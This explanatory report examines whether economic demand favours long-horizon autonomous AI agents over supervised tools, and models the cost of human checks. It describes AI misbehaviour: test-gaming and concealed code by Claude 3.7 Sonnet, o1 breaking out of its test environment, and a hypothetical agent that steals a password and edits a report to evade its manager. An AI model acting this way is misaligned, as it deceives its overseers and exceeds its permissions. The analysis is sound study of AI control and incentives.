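# Does economic demand favour long-horizon autonomous AI agents?

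## What the claim says and how it could be tested

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that can use tools to run code, send messages or change records, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale, and other trades have begun to try them. People who study AI disagree about what buyers will want from agents. Some expect competition to push firms towards agents that work for long stretches with few human checks and pursue broad goals. Others think most of the profit in automation lies in specific tasks done under human supervision, and that a firm gains little, or loses, by giving agents more autonomy.

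The disagreement matters because the first view is one step in an argument about losing control of AI. In that argument, AI becomes economically important, markets favour autonomous agents over more limited systems, these agents pursue goals on a large scale, and people may lose the ability to stop or correct them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument in six premises, the second of which is that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy capable systems that make and carry out plans with a good understanding of how power works. He assesses each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, so a reader can accept that such systems are feasible and still doubt that anyone will have much reason to build them.

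The market step has received less attention than the steps around it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, labels this premise "Incentives" but focuses on later ones. The research group AI Impacts started a wiki page titled *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* As of its last edit in July 2024, the page's only substantive sentence was that agentic systems will probably often be commercially desirable. This report covers only the market step. Whether people could keep control of very capable agents is a separate question with its own literature.

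### Terms

A *tool AI* supplies information or proposals, which a person then acts on or discards. An *AI agent* takes the actions itself. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, makes the same distinction, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* adds that the model must decide for itself how to do the job instead of following a fixed script. In practice, the system plans, acts, takes in the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs human input.

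This distinction concerns a system's outputs and doesn't specify what happens inside it. Carlsmith notes that a program that only answers questions may still do a good deal of planning to reach its answer. A person who carries out all of a tool AI's proposals without reading them has turned the tool into something close to an agent.

*Supervision* is human control of an agent, by approving actions beforehand, watching and interrupting, or reviewing the result. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade agents by the user's role. The user may be an operator who commands each sub-task, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver whom the agent consults only at failures and risky steps, or an observer with activity logs and an off switch. Products mix these roles. In Anthropic's products, for example, a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require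 approval before it sends an invitation, or can approve a whole plan at the start rather than each step.

A *bounded task* has a stated end point, limited permissions and a result that someone checks. An *open-ended goal*, such as "make this shop profitable", has no set end and leaves the means to the agent.

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system picks and adapts its actions to bring about an outcome, including when obstacles arise. The term describes behaviour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a chess program that reliably works towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays, which can be observed without assuming that the program wants anything. A system can also be strongly goal-directed within a very small world. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, plans its moves but models nothing beyond the board.

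### Four claims that the word "autonomy" runs together

People who say that markets favour autonomous AI may mean any of these:

1. **Longer tasks.** Buyers want AI systems to complete longer pieces of work.
2. **Fewer checks.** Buyers want people to approve or inspect less of that work.
3. **Open-ended goals.** Buyers want to hand over an objective and leave the means to the system.
4. **Unassigned goals.** The resulting systems pursue goals beyond what anyone assigned to them.

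A hypothetical accounts department shows how they differ. At first, its agent matches one invoice by reading it, finding the purchase order and delivery note, comparing quantities and prices, and recording a match. A clerk then confirms the match and pays the invoice. The matching would take a person perhaps five minutes.

The firm then has the agent close the month's books, which means reconciling the bank statement, posting the accruals, chasing discrepancies and drawing up the accounts. This might take an accountant four days. The task is far longer but still bounded. It ends when the books balance, and the financial controller signs off the result. The agent can write to the ledger but cannot move money. Supervision may well have gone up, since the controller now spends an afternoon on review where the clerk spent a few seconds. A firm that buys this agent has shown that it wants longer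 tasks done, but not that it wants fewer checks. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, gives two reasons why longer tasks need not come with fewer checks. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. And an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each remaining intervention takes more labour.

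Next the agent runs the payables department. It pays listed suppliers on the due date, up to a limit, without anyone confirming individual payments, and a manager reads a weekly report of exceptions. People check the agent's work far less than before, but its goal is still only to pay the firm's bills when they are due. Payroll software worked in much the same way long before AI agents existed. A firm's willingness to drop approvals is therefore weak evidence that it wants to hand over open-ended goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), treat autonomy and goal complexity as separate dimensions of an agent.

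Finally, the finance director tells the agent to "improve cash flow". This time the agent has no end point and no list of means. It could renegotiate terms with suppliers, offer customers a discount for early payment, or withhold money from small suppliers who are unlikely to sue. The director might be appalled by the last option, but it still pursues the goal she set, with permissions she granted, and the fault lies in how she stated the objective.

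Suppose instead that the agent finds the treasurer's password in a shared folder and uses it to draw on a credit line, or edits the exceptions report so that the manager won't reverse its late payments. The agent is now working towards access to the bank, or freedom from the manager's interference, although nobody assigned it either goal. The fourth claim is about goals like these, and it needs its own evidence. An agent that pays an invoice twice because it misread a date is not evidence for it. Carlsmith distinguishes mistakes from unassigned goals with the example of a trading system that loses money on a wrong forecast. Its designers did not intend the loss, but nothing was wrong with its objective.

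Demand for systems with open-ended goals also does not show that those systems would be dangerous. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes systems that use strategic plans and business forecasts to make Walmart as profitable as possible, but rarely do anything shocking, because their designers never built that pattern of behaviour into them. Thorstad adds that the degree of power-seeking matters. Money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank. The argument about losing control requires agents that would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, which is far more extreme than stealing a password in one accounts department.

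An agent on a strictly bounded task might also use the same password, just to finish the month-end close on time. So even if firms avoided open-ended goals, that would be only partly reassuring about unassigned goals.

### Economic selection and technical possibility

*Economic selection* is the process by which buyers, competitors and investors make some designs spread and others disappear, whether or not anyone intends the overall result. In the payables department, a buyer would compare an agent that pays on its own with one that waits for a clerk, and keep whichever leaves more money after the clerk's wages and the cost of mistaken payments. If the unsupervised version won, rival firms would carry higher costs until they copied it. Developers would put their training and engineering budgets into the design that brings in revenue, so it would improve while the other stagnated. If mistaken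 payments cost more than clerks do, the same process would favour the supervised design.

None of this follows just because a model *could* run the department. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates what an agent can do and what its owner allows on separate scales, with capability informing permission but not determining it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that users gave its coding agent less latitude than the company judged its models could handle, a gap it called "deployment overhang". The gap might mean there is room for growth, as a company that sells agents will naturally assume, or it might equally mean that buyers considered the extra latitude and declined it.

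Selection can also spread a property that no buyer asked for. Carlsmith gives the example of a market for tables. If flammable wood is the cheapest material, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would pay as much or more for fire-resistant ones. Goal-directedness could spread in the same way, as a by-product of the cheapest way to train a capable system, and a survey of what buyers want would not detect it. AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?* lists two routes to goal-directedness that don't depend on economic incentives: training may produce goal-directed systems by accident, and systems with some goal-directedness may tend to acquire more. Evidence for either route would not show what markets favour.

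A good test of selection would give buyers a real choice. Ideally, a seller would offer the same model for the same task in a supervised and an unsupervised form, at the same price, and someone would record which version each firm still used a year later, after a few things had gone wrong. Real evidence falls short of this in ways that one can name beforehand:

- When approvals drop after the release of a new model, the model may simply make fewer mistakes.
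- When they drop between releases, the product's settings may explain part of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the later decline may just be users adjusting the settings to taste.
- One trade can dominate the figures. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in the company's sample of traffic from outside developers, and people can test software before they release it, which is not true of most payments.

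### Time horizon, run length and autonomy

People in this debate conflate three measures. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Run length* is how long an agent works, or how many actions it takes, before it stops or a person intervenes. *Autonomy* is the share of decisions an agent makes without a person's approval.

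To measure a model's time horizon, METR has skilled people attempt a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that this is not how long an agent can act on its own. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the horizon was nearly five hours. At about that time, the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. These figures are compatible because five hours is the time a person would need. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, and in real use they stop to ask questions and users interrupt them.

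The accounts agent is another example of how run length and task length can differ. It may run in the payables department for a month without a pause, but its work there is still short by METR's definition, under which a thousand one-hour problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Processing ten thousand invoices is likewise a five-minute task done ten thousand times. The month-end close is a long task because each correction can expose another discrepancy, yet a fast agent might finish it in forty minutes.

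Autonomy varies separately from both. The same model doing the same close may post every entry itself or wait for the controller to approve each one. Anthropic therefore describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Such benchmarks cannot measure how much freedom people give an agent. The share of unapproved decisions is also a flawed measure because it counts all decisions equally. An agent that handles 99 trivial entries alone and asks about one large payment scores as highly autonomous, even though a person made the most important decision.

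A rising time horizon, then, shows that longer tasks have become feasible. It is not a record of what anyone wants to buy.

### What each side predicts

*The AI Risk Spectrum* calls the economic incentives to build agents inexorable, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that competition is already selecting for more autonomous systems. Carlsmith also leans towards the view that markets will favour agents, but with more reservations. By contrast, *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. Grace doubts that the most goal-directed systems are the most profitable.

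The two camps partly agree. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also predicts that human approval of every action will mostly lose out to less safe arrangements or decay into rubber-stamping. Fewer approvals would therefore fit either view, and it would be more informative to see whether monitoring, narrow permissions and review replace them. Longer runs are also weak evidence, because a supervised agent on a bounded task can run for hours. The type of goal that firms assign and what they do after an agent fails should distinguish the positions better. The entries below are inferences from the two positions, not forecasts published by either side.

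| | If markets favour long-horizon autonomous agents | If bounded, supervised automation stays competitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Run length** | Rises in many trades, including work that firms could split at review points | Rises where results are easy to test; elsewhere levels off at the points where someone reviews the work |
| **Approvals** | Fall, and monitoring and review thin out with them | Fall for single actions, while monitoring, permission limits and review of results grow |
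| **Type of goal** | Firms move from set tasks to standing objectives such as "improve cash flow" | Firms go on assigning tasks with an end point, though longer ones |
| **Response to failures** | Firms patch the agent and soon restore its latitude, because rivals have kept theirs | Firms cut permissions or withdraw the agent, and careless suppliers lose business |

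## Arguments that markets favour agents, and the replies

The argument over whether buyers will want agents grew out of a proposal to build tools instead. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example of a tool, Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. According to *Tool AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, Karnofsky agreed that agents with general intelligence would be dangerous but thought nobody needed to build them.

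Karnofsky described both tools and agents as working in two steps. The program first calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the data it has. A tool then displays that action along with its likely results and the main alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. He believed that programmers could separate the two steps in most or all modern software. If so, they could build a tool with general intelligence that calculates actions without carrying them out, and it would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. In an accounts department, for example, every AI system would only propose payments, and a clerk would make them.

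The proposal only works commercially if firms that keep the clerk can survive against firms that don't.

### People as the bottleneck

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs, which leave decisions to people, can't compete with agent AIs. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process can speed up when one step stays slow. If people take a share *h* of the original time and the machine's part becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*) times faster. This never exceeds 1/*h*, however large *k* grows. If people take 10% of the time, the process can become at most ten times faster. In Gwern's own example, a person causes half the delay in a trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast.

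The law also implies that the gain from removing people grows as machines improve. If a job takes 100 minutes and a person's checks account for ten of them, removing the person saves only 10% of the time. If better software then cuts the machine's part from 90 minutes to ten, the job takes 20 minutes, and removing the person halves that. Once the machine's part takes one minute, the checks take up ten of the remaining eleven minutes, and removing the person makes the job eleven times faster. Gwern adds that a firm may at this point accept an AI that is worse than the person in many respects, because it is so much faster or cheaper.

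Amdahl's law is about elapsed time in a process where each step waits for the one before. In many business processes, work can be done in parallel or isn't urgent. Ten clerks can check ten payments at once, which costs wages but removes the queue, and a payment due on Friday doesn't need to be ready on Tuesday morning rather than Tuesday afternoon. The law's limit on speedup matters most where rivals compete on reaction time.

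Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, has a more general answer. People can participate in an automated process, which can delay it, or they can guide it by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it and step in when something looks unsafe. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, so they need not slow the process down. Drexler makes this argument about research that improves AI technology, and he expects applications with direct effects on the world to raise different problems. Still, it fits the payables department quite well, because a manager can set a payment limit and read the log without delaying payments. Amdahl's law is a reason to drop approvals, so it supports the claim about fewer checks, but it is no reason to drop the limit or the log.

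Monitoring has its own weakness, because the monitor has to act before the damage is done. Gwern, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, writes that a high-frequency trading firm could not be profitable with many people in its loops, so when something goes wrong, those people may not find the problem before the losses mount. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight sent a flood of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

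Trading did not go back to human approval afterwards. The relevant safeguard was the pre-trade risk limit, software that automatically blocks an order before it reaches the exchange if it exceeds a set size or amount of credit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had required brokers to have such controls since 2011, and in 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that its own were inadequate. By then investors had rescued the firm and it had merged with a competitor. Competition on speed kept removing people from individual trades, but the programs still worked within limits that people had set.

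So high-frequency trading is good evidence that markets favour fewer checks, but poor evidence that they favour open-ended goals. The firm's goal of making as much profit as it can is open-ended, but its program can only place and cancel orders. Drexler similarly accepts that machines will make "tactical" decisions, such as those in missile guidance and trading, because they are faster. He expects people to keep making strategic decisions, which allow them more time and have more at stake. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that a strategy people chose slowly can still include fast responses. American planners, for example, have revised the country's nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for a very swift counterstrike.

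This answer works only if the people choosing among the options can judge them. Gwern doubts that they will. A system's summary may leave out the most important drawback, and the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. Supervision can then decline even if no buyer chooses an agent over a tool.

Autopilots are Gwern's other well-known example. He says that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and that it's unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer overall. Accident figures can't settle that, because they include pilots' mistakes but omit the failures that pilots corrected. American rules require at least two pilots on an airline flight, so the presence of two pilots doesn't show that airlines want them. The autopilot does show how much autonomy a system can have within a bounded task. It adjusts the controls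 for hours without needing approval, but the crew chose the route and altitude, and the flight has a definite end.

Chess is a harder case for defenders of supervision, because human involvement made the result worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", a person plays with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now mostly prepare openings. Drexler's point about having time to deliberate doesn't help if deliberation makes the decision worse. But chess has complete rules and an undisputed result. A payment agent that saves cash by annoying a supplier may do damage that doesn't appear in anyone's figures until the supplier leaves, and a person who knows the supplier can still help with such decisions.

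A less famous example in Gwern's essay comes closer to an open-ended goal. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It then adopted reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its choices, so that the system took account of each recommendation's later effects. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could lead users "toward a different state". The objective had no end point, and the system found its own means of pursuing it. YouTube adopted this method for commercial reasons, which is evidence that open-ended goals can pay. However, the system could only choose videos, so its goal was much broader than its permissions.

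Gwern thinks all these cases arise because buyers want outcomes and treat advice as a poor substitute. He writes that people don't want directions, they want to be at their destination. That seems right, but arriving somewhere is a bounded task, and so is finding a particular old photo, another of his examples. Only the trader's wish for a "money pump" is open-ended. Gwern also allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

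### An agent can always act as a tool

Gwern also gives a shorter argument, which he calls a trivial proof, that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, which is all a tool does, so it can always match the tool, and it does better whenever further action helps. In mathematical terms, the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any subset.

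That is true of the best possible agent, but the one a firm buys will sometimes act when it should have held back. Gwern himself says that the agent needs enough data to learn where its actions don't help, and a long enough horizon to make exploration worthwhile. Suppose that a clerk costs $2 per payment and catches every bad one, while the agent on its own wrongly releases one payment in 2,000, at a loss of $10,000. The agent's errors cost an average of $5 per payment, so the firm does better with the clerk. If the agent errs only once in 20,000 payments, its errors cost 50 cents per payment, and the firm may do better with the agent. The proof assumes that the agent knows when not to act, and that this knowledge costs nothing. When neither assumption holds, how much checking is worth paying for is a question for formal models.

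Giving an agent permission to act can also be risky even when its judgement is good. If a tool accepts a forged invoice, a clerk still has to approve the payment, but an agent with payment rights would send the money itself. Firms often withhold powers from employees they trust, for example by requiring two signatures on a large cheque.

The superset argument works better as an explanation of what developers will build. A developer whose system can act can sell it to cautious buyers, who keep every approval switched on, and to bold ones, who don't, while a developer with a pure tool can sell only to the cautious ones. We would therefore expect the market to be full of systems capable of autonomy, however much of that autonomy customers use.

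### Better learning through action

The second part of Gwern's reply, which he considers more important, is that agents will also be more intelligent. Choosing is useful at every level of a learning system. A system can choose which parts of an input to examine closely, how long to compute before answering, which examples to train on and which experiments to run.

The gain is easiest to see in *active learning*, where a program picks which examples people label. Suppose it has to find the risk score, between 0 and 1, above which auditors reject an invoice. With randomly chosen invoices, the number of labels it needs for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, so an error of one thousandth takes roughly 1,000 labels. If it can choose, it requests a label for an invoice in the middle of the range, discards the half that the label rules out, and repeats. It then needs about log₂(1/ε) labels,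 or about ten for the same error. Gwern cites a gain of this order for a toy problem, and much smaller gains, of 50% or more, for some statistical experiments.

He also points to AlphaGo, which became about as good as a professional by first learning to predict human moves. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, which took it into positions that appeared in no human game. A related problem is that a system trained only on records of competent people never encounters the situations they avoid, so it may fail badly as soon as it leaves the routine.

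This is a persuasive account of how to make AI systems capable, but it is much less relevant to supervision, because most of the "actions" it describes take place inside the computer. A program that uses more computation on a difficult invoice does nothing that a clerk would need to approve. Once AlphaGo has learned from its own games, it can show its best move to a human player as easily as play it, so Karnofsky's two steps can still be separated. Drexler similarly separates the systems that develop AI products from the products themselves. A developer can use as much trial and error as it likes and then release a component that no longer changes.

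The exception is learning that requires live experiments. A system that learns which reminder letters get customers to pay has to send some letters, and if a person must approve each one, it can learn only at that person's pace. Gwern suspects that even Google Maps learns this way. He assumes that Google constantly tests variations on its users to increase usage, and that their responses feed back into the system. Google Maps is a tool that suggests routes to drivers, but the larger system, which experiments on them for a commercial objective, looks to Gwern more like an agent. In such cases his two arguments reinforce each other, and there is real pressure to have fewer human checks.

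### Whether valuable work needs planners

Carlsmith's argument is more about what the systems can do than what they are allowed to do. His second premise concerns capable systems that make and carry out plans, which he calls *agentic planning*, and have enough *strategic awareness* to predict the effects of, say, having more computing power or being switched off. If such systems are possible and affordable, he puts the probability of strong incentives to build them at 80%, though he asks readers to treat the number as tentative.

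He has three reasons:

- Planning is useful. Selling a product or running a research programme means choosing actions by their likely results, often in a new situation with little room for trial and error.
- Available techniques may favour it. Even if a simpler system could do each task, the cheapest way to automate many tasks with little data on any of them may be to train one general planner and adapt it.
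- Planning may arise as a by-product of sophistication. A developer might train a system only to predict text and get one that plans internally, without intending it or even being able to tell.

Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that such systems had no special advantage.

The 80% is not a probability that markets will favour autonomy, because even a system that only answers questions can count as a planner, and a firm can approve every step that a planner proposes. His first reason mainly supports the claim about longer tasks. It supports open-ended goals only where a firm hands over the objective as well as the work. The other two reasons explain how a system could come to plan strategically without any demand for that ability. Strategic planning would make unassigned goals more dangerous, but these reasons don't show that such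 goals will occur.

He also gives the case for the remaining 20%. Translation and the classification of proteins don't seem to need planning. People have often argued that machines will need the abilities humans use for a task, and he thinks these arguments have a poor track record. Complex work may also divide into modules. In his example, four systems do a chief executive's strategic planning. One generates plans, one predicts their effect on earnings, one predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and one splits the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue higher earnings, though no single module does, so dividing the work doesn't remove goal-directedness. It does let a person take over a step, although Carlsmith expects pressure to replace that person as the other modules get faster.

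Drexler imagines a whole economy along these lines. Buyers want a service, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability that an AI system could have. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had objected to this kind of view. He argued that a modern economy contains too many tasks for special-purpose software, and that some tasks would change before anyone finished writing the software for them. Drexler's answer is to automate software development. If AI systems can develop new services on demand, the development process as a whole has general ability and no single agent needs it. In his example of engineering design, one component discusses with the client what to build, another turns the discussion into specifications, and a third generates designs and tests them in simulation. Human oversight adds value here because finding out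 what the client wants is part of the job.

The industry hasn't developed quite as Drexler described. Anthropic's chatbot and its coding agent run on the same general-purpose models, which is closer to what one would expect from Bostrom's objection and Carlsmith's second reason. But a general model can still do specialised work. A firm that gives one access only to invoices and purchase orders has bought something very like one of Drexler's services. His list of services includes stable, task-focused agents, so his position is compatible with agents doing longer tasks or being checked less often. He sees little practical incentive to build a general agent that modifies itself and pursues goals of its own, but he thinks somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to.

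Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, considers a future that relies on AI tools rather than agents incoherent, or at least very implausible. In a sequence of posts on agency, he predicts that once human-level agents are possible, they will beat teams of people with tools in every important competition, including for money. He put the sequence aside before finishing it and described it as a quick substitute for rigorous research he had not got round to, so the published argument does not fully support such a strong prediction. The prediction also depends on a demanding condition, that agents match people at everything, including knowing what the customer wants. If they do, a human partner would contribute little and would add wages and delay.

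In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman argued nearly the opposite. They said the world is too unpredictable for extra computing power to help much with very long plans, so machines' advantage over people shrinks as the horizon gets longer. People using AI systems for specialised, short-term work could then compete with an AI that has long-term goals. Evidence from chess supports Kokotajlo, and evidence from running companies may support Barak and Edelman, but neither side has evidence from a direct test of a human-level agent.

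Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposes a compromise in the essay just before his *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). Because people build AI to achieve their goals, one would expect the *combination* of person and machine to be goal-directed, but the machine alone need not be. A person might decide each morning what the system should do, and the system might plan only for that day. Shah thinks this arrangement could be extremely powerful, though he doesn't claim that it would be safe. For a firm, it would mean a series of fairly long bounded tasks with a human decision between them, which would satisfy demand for longer tasks without any open-ended goal. He concedes that goal-directed behaviour is one of the few known ways to get solutions that no human would have thought of, such as AlphaGo's move 37. He also expects people to build goal-directed systems by default,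 because the things they want from AI are easy to phrase as goals.

### Persistence as a product of training

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training tends to produce persistent agents, whether or not anyone wants them. Developers grow AI systems by training instead of designing their behaviour piece by piece, and as training makes the systems more effective, it tends to make them more "driven". During a long task, something usually goes wrong, such as a missing file or a test that fails for no good reason. Training rewards attempts that find a way round the obstacle, but not attempts that give up. Over many tasks, this strengthens a general habit of getting round obstacles, which may later include rules or people.

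If this is right, demand for longer tasks leads to systems that resist being stopped, even if every buyer would prefer systems that don't. This is the only argument here that directly links what the market rewards to systems having goals that nobody assigned.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the available training methods reward cheating whenever the model gets away with it. One of their examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes made a program pass its tests by returning the expected answers directly or by changing the tests. Users reported that it also hid this code in other files. Neither the users nor Anthropic had asked for any of this. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

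In both cases the model was still working on its assignment, or on a distorted version of it, since passing the tests was a proxy for writing a good program. The examples are evidence that training can produce unwanted ways of pursuing an assigned goal, but weaker evidence that it produces goals of the system's own or goals that last beyond the task. The If Anyone Builds It supplement also cites METR's measurements, arguing that longer tasks require more initiative. They often do, but that initiative can stay within a bounded task.

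Buyers' reactions push the other way, at least partly. Customers who notice that a program only appears to work will complain, as Claude's users did, and this gives the developer a commercial reason to train the behaviour away. But the pressure applies only to cheating that someone detects. Carlsmith makes the same point about lying, arguing that if developers penalise a system for its lies, it may learn to avoid only the ones they would catch.

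Shah had a different reason to doubt that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce agents with long-term goals. It teaches a system to do well within a training episode, so training a chief executive would require many complete attempts at the job, each lasting years. A model might learn from partial attempts and generalise, but Shah thought this unlikely, though he said he would not be surprised if some other method got round the problem. The objection applies less to software, where a coding task lasts hours, a computer can run thousands of attempts at once, and tests score each attempt automatically. Running a company for a year has none of these advantages. Training may therefore produce agents that can complete longer bounded tasks in software well before it produces good managers of open-ended goals elsewhere.

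A more abstract argument is that goal-directedness will strengthen itself. A system with inconsistent preferences wastes opportunities by its own standards, so it has a reason to make them more consistent. This argument is about the system's own incentives rather than demand from buyers. Shah rejected this "coherence argument", and Grace (2021) defended a version of it against him, but by 2022 she was stressing its limits. In her example, an entity prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still as circular as before. She guesses that most repairs would work better than this one.

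### How much goal-directedness is worth paying for

Most of these arguments treat goal-directedness as something a system either has or lacks. Grace treats it as a matter of degree, which changes the economic question. Her scale runs from a thermostat to a machine that would buy up research laboratories and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She calls the systems in between *weak pseudo-agents*. They make a desired outcome much more likely in ordinary circumstances but don't search for strange new routes to it or try to make themselves more single-minded. She imagines a robot that tidies a house reliably by following a huge number of if-then rules and has no tendency to become more ambitious.

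In reply to the claim about open-ended goals, Grace agrees that buyers will pay for some goal-directedness, because it saves them the work of turning an objective into instructions, but she asks why they would pay for as much as they can get. If a strongly goal-directed system tends to do harm whenever its user has stated the goal slightly wrong, as people who worry about AI risk themselves believe, then the user has a reason to buy a less goal-directed one. For example, a finance director who wants better cash flow will not want an agent that withholds money from any supplier too poor to sue. As minor evidence, Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

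One scenario she sketched in 2022 is already out of date. In it, demand is mostly for systems that transform an input in a known way, as image generators do, and little is for systems that try to bring about an outcome, which coding agents now do every day. Her main point still holds, because a coding agent that fixes a bug and stops is a long way from the mining empire.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to control, predicting that poorly controlled AI will be bad for business. This is a reply to Gwern's argument about competitive pressure, since a rival that drops the checks gains speed but also has to deal with the resulting errors and angry customers. Knight Capital fits their view because the firm had defective controls and nearly failed. The case also fits Gwern's view, since Knight's competitors kept trading without people in the loop.

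The reply is strongest where failures are frequent and visible and the firm itself pays for them. It is weaker when the costs fall on others. Grace accepts this, and for that reason expects the market to settle on more agency than would be best for society. The reply is also weaker when failures are rare. If an unsupervised agent saves a firm $1 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 million loss, the expected loss is $2 million a year, so using the agent loses money on average. Yet about nine in ten firms that adopt it will avoid the loss for their first ten years, and to their competitors they will seem to have made the right choice.

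## Economic models of when human checks are worth their cost

A firm that uses an agent has to decide how much work the agent does before a person checks it. Checking more often costs more in wages, but it catches mistakes before they spoil as much work. Economists have only recently begun to model this choice for AI. The small calculation below introduces their papers, but it uses invented numbers and isn't taken from any of them.

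### How long to let an agent run

Suppose an agent works through *n* steps and a person then checks the whole block. Each step costs *w* and goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The check costs *c* and always finds a failure, after which the agent redoes the block. A block is clean with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, so the agent needs 1/(1 − *e*)^*n* attempts on average, and each attempt costs *nw* + *c*. The cost per good step is therefore:

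(*nw* + *c*) / (*n*(1 − *e*)^*n*)

With steps at $1 and checks at $10, two agents of different reliability compare as follows.

| Steps between checks | Cost per good step if 1 step in 1,000 fails | Cost per good step if 1 step in 10,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11.01 | $11.00 |
| 10 | $2.02 | $2.00 |
| 95 | $1.22 | $1.12 |
| 311 | $1.41 | $1.06 |
| 1,000 | $2.75 | $1.12 |

The cheapest interval between checks is about 95 steps for the first agent and about 311 for the second. Checking every step costs the first agent's owner about nine times as much as checking every 95. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also notes, without giving numbers, that confirming every action can eliminate the value of delegation.

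When *e* is small, the best interval is close to √(*c*/(*ew*)) − *c*/(2*w*). Because of the square root, an agent that is ten times as reliable should run only about three times as long between checks. Its 50% horizon, the number of steps at which it has an even chance of a clean run, would rise tenfold, from about 693 to about 6,930. A buyer would also check either agent well before its 50% horizon. At the best interval, a block is clean 91% of the time for the less reliable agent and 97% for the more reliable one.

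Checking more often than necessary costs fairly little here. A firm that bought the more reliable agent but still checked every 95 steps would pay about 5% more per good step than it had to. A rival could exploit that in a business with thin margins, but in other businesses a manager might well pay it for peace of mind.

The best interval between checks depends on prices as well as reliability. If a step costs ten cents instead of a dollar, the first agent's best interval rises from 95 steps to about 270, because wasted work costs less. If steps still cost a dollar but better review software cuts the cost of a check to $2.50, the interval falls to about 49. Cheaper computing therefore makes checks less frequent even if agents don't improve, while better review tools make them more frequent.

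### Actions that cannot be undone

So far, a failure has only meant redoing the block. But a firm usually can't take back a payment to a fraudster, so for actions like this the check has to come first. As in the earlier comparison of a clerk with a payment agent, approval beforehand is worth its cost when *e* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *L* is the loss from a wrong action. If the first agent's error would lose $100,000, skipping the approval costs $100 on average and keeping it costs $10, so the firm should keep it.

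At that price, the first agent needs approval for any action that could lose more than $10,000, while the more reliable second agent needs it only for actions that could lose more than $100,000. As agents improve, only actions with larger potential losses need approval.

The firm can also reduce *L*. If the agent can't pay out more than $5,000 at a time, skipping approval costs at most $5 per payment on average, so a $10 approval costs more than it saves. High-frequency trading firms did roughly this when they replaced human approval with software limits. Alternatively, the bank can hold each payment for a day so that the firm can recall it, which turns a wrong payment into ordinary rework. Both changes make human approvals rarer without broadening the agent's goal.

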